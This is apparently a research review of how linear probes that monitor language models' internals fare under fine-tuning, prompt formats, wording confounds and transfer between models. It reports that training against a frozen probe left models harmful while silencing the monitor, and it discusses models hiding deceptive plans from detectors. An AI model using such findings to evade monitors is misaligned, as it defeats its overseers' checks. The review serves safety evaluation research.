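Token position is the best-tested of the remaining differences. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fitted harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data were harmless, such as general instructions or school mathematics, but 84 of the fine-tuned models became noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests.

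A chat template adds tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the model's answer. Cao and colleagues placed one probe at the last token of the request and another at the last token of the template. The frozen request probe kept 97% to 113% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests in all 138 models. The frozen template probe kept a median of 38% in the models that had become more compliant and 87% in the others. With the old threshold, the template probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the more compliant models. The request probe missed at most 3%.

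The activations at the request had moved too, often by about half the distance between the average harmful and harmless request, but the two kinds of request remained just as separated along the probe. The template's last token is different because the model computes the first word of its answer there, so training on new answers acts directly on it. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted probes for whether a request was long or short. These also weakened at the template's last token and mostly kept working at the request.

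Duan used a token that is normally part of the template, whereas Tsatsos averaged over tokens of the request. When Cao and colleagues averaged over the request's tokens, the probe kept at least 90% of its separation.

The effect might be large enough to explain Duan's big drops, even though the AUC at the template's last token never fell below 0.981. Those probes started with an AUC of 1.000 and could lose much of their separation before their AUC fell much, whereas Duan's harmfulness probes started at 0.946. On the bell-curve assumption, keeping 87% of the separation would reduce that to about 0.92, and keeping 38% would reduce it to about 0.73. These figures are only illustrations, because some of Duan's training was meant to improve safety and wouldn't necessarily have weakened refusals.

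To check whether the choice of token was responsible, Duan also tested probes on the model's response. In 12 cells, these probes lost 0.082 and those on the prompt lost 0.030. Duan takes this as evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one prompt token. But the response comes after the template, so the test doesn't show whether a probe on the request's own words would still have worked after the update.

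It is also unclear how well the probes at the request would do on harder prompts. Cao and colleagues took the harmful and harmless requests from different collections, and their probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly from the start. But the contrast between the two tokens persisted with requests from new sources, where the probes were weaker.

The drop in separation at the template's last token is a failure if the probe is used to catch harmful requests, but it helps an evaluator who wants to know whether the model is still inclined to refuse. Separation fell most in the models that had become most compliant (rank correlation −0.87), so the old probe was partly tracking a real change in the models.

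### The same probe under different prompts

The format of the prompt can matter even when the token and the property stay the same. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones, then trained the models on about 40,000 invented documents at a time. The documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 with an odd habit, such as promoting itself. The researchers either trained an adapter directly on the chat model or trained it on the base model and then added it to the chat model, a method they call grafting.

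The table shows the AUC of the frozen probes on unrelated facts, averaged over four habits. The researchers presented the same statements as plain text, in chat format, and in chat format with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) about PRISM-4.

| Model | Training | Plain text | Chat format | PRISM-4 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
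| Qwen3-14B | On the chat model | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | On the chat model | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The starting value of 1.00 makes the probes look better than they are, since the Qwen probes averaged 0.947 on kinds of statement they hadn't been fitted on. Still, the Qwen probes clearly got worse in chat format after training, and a developer who tested them only on plain text would find almost no damage. The most extreme case was a Qwen variant in which the researchers marked every training document with a tag and applied the adapter at 1.5 times its normal strength. The probes' average AUC on this variant was 0.994 on plain text and 0.797 with the PRISM-4 prompt.

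This is another possible reason that Tsatsos, who ran even the chat models on raw text, got mild results. The comparison between grafting and direct training also shows that the same documents can do more or less damage depending on which version of the model is trained on them.

Nutter and colleagues wanted to measure whether training had changed the model's beliefs about what exists, and they used these unrelated facts to check the probes. On Qwen, the frozen probe's AUC for telling real people, places and companies from fictional or invented ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training. At least part of that fall probably reflects a change in the model rather than a failure of the probe, because the probe could still sort unrelated facts fairly well and the model's own answers had changed too. The average probability the model gave to invented things being real rose from about 6%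 to 60%.

### Beyond small open models

Most of these results come from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the probes detect some version of harmfulness. The truth probes held up better on Llama-3.3-70B than on Qwen3-14B, but the two models come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size. Nutter and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and the frozen probe kept an AUC of 1.000. That test covered only one habit, with one training run per method, and used only plain text, where most of the damage in Qwen had not shown up.

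There is even less evidence about long runs of reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos applied base-model probes to models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because their activations had barely changed (cosine similarities of 0.9998 or more), so they did not really test the probes.

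Google already uses probes in production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The public measurements of how probes made before an update perform after it come from open models. None of the experiments described here takes a probe trained on one release of a frontier model and tests it on the next release without retraining it.

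## How can an outdated check pass when it should fail?

A developer who tests an old probe on labelled prompts after each update will notice if its AUC has dropped. But a probe can do well on that test and still give a false pass. It may separate the test prompts by their wording, which no update changes. It may measure information that the model still represents but no longer uses in its answers. Or the developer may have trained the model to lower the probe's score, so a low score is evidence of little beyond that training.

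### Probes that respond to wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted harmfulness probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from one public collection and the harmful ones from another. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. Prompts from elsewhere gave very different results:

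| Test prompts | Harmful? | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Yes | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Yes | 0–43% |
| Dolly | No | 5–21% |
| Harmful requests with the danger edited out | No | 63–92% |
| Those edited requests, reworded | No | 0–17% |
| Safe prompts from XSTest | No | 40–80% |

(The ranges cover several models and training sets, and not every probe took every test.)

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so every prompt that a probe didn't flag was a false pass. Using a larger model didn't prevent these misses, and one probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught only 0.5% of HarmBench. A badly placed threshold could cause such misses, but it can't fully explain them, because 9 of the 14 probes flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts. A probe that usually gave harmful prompts higher scores would normally flag a larger share of them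 than of harmless prompts at any threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes were responding to by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful request and keep the rest. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these harmless prompts. This is a hard test, because each prompt differs from a harmful one by only a word or two. But when GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, most of the false alarms disappeared, so the probes must have relied heavily on the phrasing of the harmful collection. The false alarms on XSTest suggest that they also responded to single words such as "kill".

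When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, each answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every collection. The models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but wording was an easier way to separate the training prompts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that this fault is inherent to probing, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections with different styles, which made it especially easy for probes to tell them apart by wording. Tsatsos fitted probes on safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, and the probes did well on XSTest but much worse on OR-Bench. Better training data therefore probably reduces the problem without removing it.

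### A baseline that never sees the model

The easiest way to expose this fault is to fit a second classifier on the text alone. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a decades-old method. For each word, or run of two or three words, it estimates how much more common the word is in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, then multiplies these ratios to score a prompt. Suppose "bomb" is 20 times as common in the harmful prompts and "recipe" is a tenth as common. A prompt with both scores 20 × 0.1 = 2, which counts as harmful unless its other words bring the score below 1.

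This word-counting classifier was right for 84% to 100% of prompts, depending on the pair of collections, and for most pairs it exceeded 95%. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were right 94% to 98% of the time. If counting words gets 96% of a test right, a probe's score of 99% on the same test is little evidence that it can detect anything else. The comparison doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, since two classifiers can agree for different reasons. Proving that would take an experiment such as the one with rewritten prompts.

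The baseline matters even more after an update. If a probe relies on wording, its AUC will hardly change as long as the new model still represents the words, even if the model has become much worse at recognising harm. A stable AUC may therefore mean either that the model still recognises harm as well as before or that the probe could never have detected a decline.

### What a model represents and what it uses

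A probe that measures the right information can also give a false pass if the model doesn't use that information, just as the faulty `withdraw` doesn't use the result of its call. Laubrock (2026) tested for this in *Represented but misread*, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant.

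The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. This task suits the purpose because the correct answer is known and all the evidence is in the prompt. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock fitted probes on each model's activations, then asked the model the question and compared the probabilities it gave to "AI" and "human" as its next word. This comparison gives each text a score, so an AUC can be computed for the model's answers as well as for the probes.

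Laubrock reports $d'$, the measure of separation from the earlier bell-curve examples. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. A negative $d'$ means human texts tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. The table shows the $d'$ of the answers before and after post-training, with the same prompt each time.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
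| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

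The probes separated the texts well in every model, but the models' answers mostly did not. An evaluator who took the newspaper probe as evidence that a model can recognise AI-written news would be wrong about the post-trained Qwen3, whose answers put about 76% of pairs in the wrong order ($d'$ = −1.01).

Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), which near chance is a loss of about 0.10 in AUC. Averaged over three versions of the prompt, the fall was 0.29. The evidence is stronger for the average than for any one model, since only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompts. The result also concerns the models' preferences more than their final answers, because in 23 of the 36 cases in the table, the model would have given the same answer to over 95% of the texts.

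In the models whose developers published intermediate versions, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt often improved the answers, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models. Post-training also changed how much the models adjusted their answers when the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI. The base models adjusted by only 6% to 51% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, while five of the six post-trained models adjusted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

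On the chat messages, a text-only baseline that counted words and word pairs reached a $d'$ of 1.73, higher than the typical probe's 1.35. The information that the models failed to use was largely ordinary vocabulary and style, so it is unsurprising that their activations retained it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can leave available information unused, but weak evidence that these models represent who wrote a text in any deeper way.

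### Testing use by swapping parts

To find out what the models use, Laubrock exchanged parts between two versions of the same model and checked whether the answers changed.

Model stitching combines the first layers of one version of a model with the remaining layers of the other. It works because both versions descend from the same weights, so the upper layers can still process the vectors they receive. Laubrock stitched together the versions of Apertus from before and after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had lowered $d'$ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. A model with the base version's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned version's other 24 scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. So the early layers mattered most, although one might expect a change in how a model answers to be in the later layers.

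Both combinations fell outside the range of the two original models, which shows that stitching can have effects of its own. On a control task of judging statements of fact, the stitched models stayed close to the originals. But the originals were good at that task, and answers near chance may be easier to disturb.

Activation patching exchanges less. Laubrock ran one version on a prompt, saved its activations at a chosen layer and set of tokens, and wrote them over the other version's activations at the same place. The question came after the text in the prompt, so the two could be exchanged separately. These are the $d'$ values for Apertus at layer 16 of 32:

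| Activations replaced | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Those of the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Those of the question | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the two versions' activations on the text at this layer made almost no difference, so those activations are practically interchangeable. Swapping their activations on the question made the fine-tuned model answer about as well as the base model and ruined the base model's answers. A probe that reads only the text activations is unlikely to distinguish the versions, even though one answers much better than the other.

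Fine-tuning had some effect on how Apertus processes the text. When Laubrock replaced the base model's activations for the text at layers 2 to 12 with those from the fine-tuned model, the base model showed 22% to 46% of the fine-tuned model's deficit. The same replacement had no such effect at any layer in OLMo 2, the only other model tested this way on authorship.

Probes moved between versions gave a matching result. Laubrock rescaled each model's activations separately, then applied a probe direction fitted on the base model to the post-trained one, and vice versa. On the text, the average loss of $d'$ never exceeded 0.15, though many of those probes were too close to perfect for the test to be very informative. On the chat messages, where the probes were further from perfect, the largest loss was 0.16. The loss was larger at the last token, where the model forms its answer, averaging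 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A loss of 0.16 would lower a probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.90, a loss of 0.7 would lower it to 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.53.

Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between harmfulness probes applied to the request and those applied at the end of the chat template. An evaluator who wants to predict the model's response but keeps the probe that best survives updates may be keeping the one with the least bearing on that response.

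### Answers that improved without the probe changing

Laubrock couldn't publish the German texts, so he repeated the main tests on a public set of 748 pairs of negated statements. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true, and its partner is false. Probes at the last token separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models also answered perfectly, but others did badly. Answers had a $d'$ of 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, which put about 73% of pairs in the wrong order.

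After post-training, the answers reached 3.10 in OLMo 2 and were perfect in Apertus. The two Gemma models also improved, but their starting scores are less reliable because their base versions rarely answered "True" or "False". A probe for truth would have given Apertus the same perfect score before post-training, when its answers were worse than guessing, and after it, when they were all correct.

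A probe fitted on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", does even worse as a check. When Laubrock applied one to the negated statements in the same base model, it tended to score false statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. Apparently it measured whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". A plain statement is true whenever they do belong together, so a test made up only of plain statements would not reveal the fault.

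Patching showed that part of the repair was in the models' activations for the statement itself, not only in how they read it afterwards. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement at layer 12 into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus and the two Gemma models, the highest share was 19% to 45%. From about the middle of the network onward, the tokens after the statement carried the difference in all four models. A further task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, was inconclusive. Probes did well, but the models' own answers stayed poor, with small changes in both directions.

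The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training damages one judgment and repairs another. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests in each to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of news articles, whose labels were either correct or random.

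| Test texts | Answers after random labels | Answers after correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbooks | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts but made them worse on chat messages, apparently because some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat. A probe fitted on news in the base model also put the chat messages in the wrong order. Its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the retrained model's answers, compared with 0.32 and 0.43 for two classifiers that used only the text. Most of the probe's correlation remained when Laubrock controlled for either text classifier, so the answers probably reflected something in the model's representation that word counts don't capture.

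Throughout, probes on the text carried over almost unchanged. A separate probe for the chat messages still had a $d'$ of at least 1.32 after the training, even though the answers to those messages were below chance. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can apparently reverse how a model uses information without disturbing a probe that detects it. The study doesn't show that the same thing caused the damage in the official post-training. The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that damage, and the models were all fairly small. Larger commercial models did somewhat better in a pilot test. They labelled few AI messages as AI, but their confidence ratings usually ranked the messages correctly.

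### Training a model to satisfy a probe

So far nobody had tried to change the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes what happens when researchers train models to lower it. The researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B that was never trained to refuse. They also trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest.

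At each step the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a probe scores every token of those answers, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max(0,\; 1+s_t) \;+\; \beta \cdot \text{drift},$$

where $s_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$, and drift measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or less. It depends only on the position of the activations, so nothing in it requires the answers themselves to be any better.

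When the probe was frozen, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful. A separate language model graded their answers, and the average harmfulness never fell below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together along the probe's direction, until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of the threshold. This is the uniform fall in scores from the earlier calculation, but here the training objective rewarded it. The two kinds of answer were still as easy to separate as before, and a new linear probe reached an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama. Anyone relying on the old probe would have concluded that the training had worked, because it no longer flagged the harmful answers.

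The researchers then refitted the probe after every training step, using the current model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers. Moving all the activations past the threshold no longer helped for long, because the threshold moved too. This time harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept at least 95% of their average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. After 50 steps, the probe's direction had turned by up to about 90°, far more than Tsatsos measured after distillation. A short run of training aimed at one direction can therefore move it much further than a long run aimed at something else.

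The drop in harmfulness is less impressive than it sounds. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers only appeared to comply, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text, which is harmless but unlikely to be what a developer wants.

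The honesty results are more convincing, because Qwen3-14B's answers stayed coherent. The test pressures the model to contradict a belief it has stated. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once. With only 100 test prompts, the difference between 0.63 and 0.75 could be chance, but the improvement over 0.47 is fairly clear.

### What stays readable

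*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* claims that this training barely damaged later monitoring. New linear probes fitted on the retrained models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before retraining, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Results on other datasets were similar, with a largest loss of 0.06. On the prompts from the honesty test itself, however, a new probe reached only 0.73 on the original model, which left little accuracy to lose, and 0.69 to 0.72 after retraining.

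These figures call for caution because the new probes had to classify fixed texts that someone else had labelled, and a probe can do that partly from the wording. In one example, the retrained Llama turns a request about a bomb into a dessert recipe, and a new probe gives its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper treats this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the recipe is harmless, and Wang and colleagues would also expect a probe that responds to trigger words to score "bomb" highly. A text-only baseline on the same answers would help separate the two explanations.

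Even if the probes do detect harm in a text, they may not detect a harmful aim that the model keeps out of its answers. The experiments also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, and earlier work has shown that people can design inputs that evade monitors of a model's internals.

### Should developers train on internals at all?

Many people in AI safety think developers should never use interpretability tools in training. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known versions of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" and urged developers to train only on a model's final outputs. They argue that training against a detector for bad thoughts rewards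 a model both for having fewer of them and for having ones that are harder to detect. The detector could then stop working when the developer needs it most.

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, argues against a blanket ban on this practice. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow stand-ins based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, might be easier to specify using internals. Researchers can measure whether this kind of training ruins interpretability tools.

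Nanda also made predictions, which the later experiments partly tested. Nanda predicted that a new probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one, and it did. Nanda also expected regular refitting to change behaviour more effectively, which proved right, but to do more damage to probes fitted later. Over 50 steps, the damage was about the same with frozen and updated probes. When the researchers discarded the probe and fitted a new one from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to monitor, a hint of the effect Nanda feared. Nanda thinks continued training of this kind will eventually make a property impossible to probe, and 50 steps on small models can't rule that out.

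The frozen-probe result supports the ban's central warning, because training against a fixed detector did make the detector useless. But the updated-probe result counts against the stronger claim that such training must hide the property from every later probe. Earlier experiments with lie detectors also had mixed results. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the quality of the detector, the training method and how far training let the model drift.

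A commenter on Nanda's post raises the main objection, which is that a developer who trains on a model's internals needs a detector that played no part in the training to know whether the bad behaviour has really disappeared. In the September experiments, a separate model graded the answers, and without it the frozen-probe runs would have looked like a success. Harmful instructions are easy to recognise in a model's answers, but successful deception isn't, and it is the case for which developers most want a probe. Nanda replies that other tools might still work when linear probes fail, but that nobody yet knows which.

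Byrnes agrees with the ban for ordinary training of language models but proposes one narrow exception. Byrnes argues that beliefs and desires in the human brain sit in separate systems that learn in different ways. With that separation, a detector could inspect the beliefs and affect only the desires, so no training signal would directly reshape what it inspects. Language models lack this separation. Byrnes later added that even with this design, if the system happened on a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the detector, the reward would still teach it to use that plan again.

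## Can a check be carried over to a new model, and does it still test anything?

A harmfulness probe's weights are specific to one model's activation space, but whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model. An evaluator who gets a new model can therefore try to find new weights that detect the same property.

The most direct way to carry a probe over to a new model is to refit it, which works even if the new model has more layers or longer activations than the old one. But refitting needs the labelled prompts, which the evaluator may not have. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, give the examples of prompts that a company has deleted or left with an outside vendor, or can't share for privacy reasons.

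Without labels, the evaluator needs another way to link the two models. One option is to use anchors, a fixed list of unlabeled texts that the evaluator runs through both models.

### Angles to shared texts

A relative representation describes a prompt's activation by its angles to the activations of the anchors. If $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, it is the list

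$$r(x) = \big[\theta(h(x), h(a_1)), \dots, \theta(h(x), h(a_k))\big], \qquad \theta(u, v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose each activation in the old model consists of two numbers. Two anchors are at (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt is at (3, 1), which makes angles of 18° and 72° with them. A new model has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, so the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−1, 0) and the prompt is at (−1, 3). A frozen probe that reads the first number gets −1 instead of 3. But the angles are still 18° and 72°, so a probe fitted on the old model's angles gives the same score on the new model.

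The angles would also stay the same if the new model doubled every activation. But some changes of coordinates that Lee and Kondor's theorem allows would alter them. For example, if the new model tripled only the second number, the prompt would be at (3, 3) and both angles would be 45°. The method therefore works only if models differ mainly by rotation and overall scale, and experiments would need to test whether they do.

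In the main experiments of *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos move probes between separately trained models. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. They use 300 or 600 anchors, taken from the same dataset as the probe's training prompts. For each new model, they pick the source probe that did best on the other models for which they have labels.

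The table gives average AUCs. The "share kept" counts only performance above chance (0.50), so a fall from 0.90 to 0.84 keeps 85% (0.34 out of 0.40). The last column is for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was not used to develop the probes.

| What the probe predicts | Fitted on the same model | Carried over | Share kept | Carried over to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose in a quiz | about 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.99 |
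| Which option is correct | 0.94 | 0.90 | 91% | 0.94 |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 0.91 | 0.85 | 85% | 0.62 |
| Whether the model's maths solution will be correct | 0.82 | 0.78 | 88% | 0.52 |

For comparison, Bakker and Louizos also moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Those probes performed at chance, as expected if the two models' coordinates are unrelated, while the probes on angles transferred well. Transfer from a small model to a much larger one also worked with little loss. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe fitted on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

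The averages hide some complete failures. On GPT-OSS, the transferred maths probe had an AUC of 0.52, while a probe fitted with GPT-OSS's own labels reached 0.785. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, every probe from another model was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although that model's own probe did well. In both cases the new model contained the information, but the transferred probes failed to detect it. An evaluator without labels for the new model could not have spotted these failures. The low safety score for GPT-OSS is harder to interpret, because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers on one of the two test sets.

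### Rotating one model onto another

Orthogonal Procrustes, a method from the 1960s, links two models more directly by finding the rotation that best turns one model's anchor activations into the other's. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations of anchor $i$ in the old and new models, after subtracting each model's average over the anchors. The method looks for the matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|R a_i - b_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I.$$

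The condition allows $R$ to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch them. (If the two models' activation vectors have different numbers of entries, a slightly weaker condition replaces it.) The solution comes from the matrix $M = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top$, which can be split into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $M = U S V^\top$, where either rotation may include a reflection. Removing the stretch gives $R = UV^\top$.

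In the two-dimensional example, take the anchors (2, 0) and (0, 1) and their opposites (−2, 0) and (0, −1), so that the average is zero. The new model turns them all by 90°, and the calculation gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The stretches in $M$ are 8 and 2, and they reflect only how widely the anchors happened to spread in each direction. Setting both to 1 leaves just the 90° turn, $R$. This turns the old probe $w = (1, 0)$ into $Rw = (0, 1)$. The new probe gives the new activation (−1, 3) a score of 3, the same as before the change.

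Duan's label-free repair of stale probes also fits a matrix to paired activations, but the two models there are versions of each other. Alpman and Altun tried Procrustes on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which makes 30 ordered pairs. Their anchors were 600 neutral sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. Their most successful probe was also the simplest, the direction from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. These are its AUCs on the first 12 pairs:

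| What the probe predicts | Fitted on the new model | Carried over | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (Anthropic's collection) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 86% |
| Whether the model gives in to the user's opinion | 0.781 | 0.707 | 74% |

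On the other 18 pairs, the shares for the first four tasks ranged from 87% to 99%. Two classifiers that saw only the text had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.73, so wording alone doesn't explain the XSTest result.

Relative representations did much worse in the same experiment, with a median AUC of 0.71 over the first four tasks, against 0.88 for Procrustes with the same simple probe. The comparison may be unfair, because Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the task's own dataset, while Alpman and Altun used unrelated sentences for both methods. The choice of anchors also affects Procrustes. Replacing the 600 neutral sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised its AUC from 0.78 to 0.89 on one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model).

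The probe's threshold doesn't carry over automatically either. When Alpman and Altun set it to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset, the transferred probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A probe fitted on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of prompts. Setting the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts brought the false-alarm rate down to about 5%. The transferred probe then caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the probe fitted on the new model.

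Transferring a probe saves surprisingly few labels. A transferred probe did about as well as a new one fitted on at most 4 labelled prompts for XSTest, about 20 for Anthropic's harmful requests or TruthfulQA, and 57 for hard maths problems. Alpman and Altun recommend refitting the probe whenever the original texts are available, and these figures support that advice.

### Properties of the text and properties of the model

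Unlike the labels in the other rows of that table, the sycophancy labels in the last row depend on the model. A request is harmful, or a maths problem hard, regardless of which model is given it, so the old labels are still right for the new model. Sycophancy, in this experiment, means that a model changes its answer to match the user's stated opinion. One model may do this on a prompt where another doesn't, so an old label can be wrong for the new model.

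The simple probe kept 74% of its above-chance performance on sycophancy. A probe fitted by logistic regression, a more common method, fell from 0.82 to 0.62 and kept less than 40%. Alpman and Altun tested whether the simple probe's loss came from errors in mapping it to the new model or from differences in how the two models behave, using prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' own answers. They first applied the probe to the old model's activations without rotating it. Its AUC was 0.913 when scored against the old model's behaviour and 0.800 when scored against the new model's. After they rotated the probe onto the new model, its AUC was 0.798. Almost the whole loss therefore came from the models behaving differently, which they did on 30% of these prompts.

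The rotation isn't always harmless. Over all 300 test prompts, it accounted for about two thirds of the simple probe's smaller loss, though that estimate is very uncertain. The test also covers only 32 claims and four models.

For an evaluator, the difference between the two kinds of property matters more than the choice of map. Suppose a developer trains a new model to be less sycophantic and succeeds. A probe that transferred perfectly from the old model would still flag the prompts on which the old model gave in, and each flag would be a false failure. If the training instead made the model give in on new kinds of prompt, the probe could not be expected to flag them, and each miss would be a false pass. Most of what evaluators want to know about a new model, such as whether it will deceive a user or refuse a dangerous request, concerns its behaviour, but the properties that transfer best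 are those that depend least on which model is being probed.

This isn't a strict rule. The option a model was about to choose is a property of its behaviour, yet it transferred almost perfectly in Bakker and Louizos's experiments. They read the activation just before the model answered, when the option was probably already determined. Differences in behaviour also probably don't fully explain the failure on GPT-OSS. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and that alone should have kept the AUC well above 0.52. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks. Bakker and Louizos suggest this may have contributed, but they can't separate it from other differences.

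### Why closer fits transferred worse

Alpman and Altun tried several maps more flexible than a rotation, including neural networks and ridge regression, which fits an arbitrary matrix with a penalty on large entries. All of them predicted anchor activations more accurately than the rotation did but transferred probes less well. With 20,000 anchors, the cosine between predicted and actual activations was 0.65 for the rotation and 0.77 to 0.81 for the flexible maps. The average AUC of the transferred probes was 0.89 for the rotation and 0.85 to 0.87 for the flexible maps.

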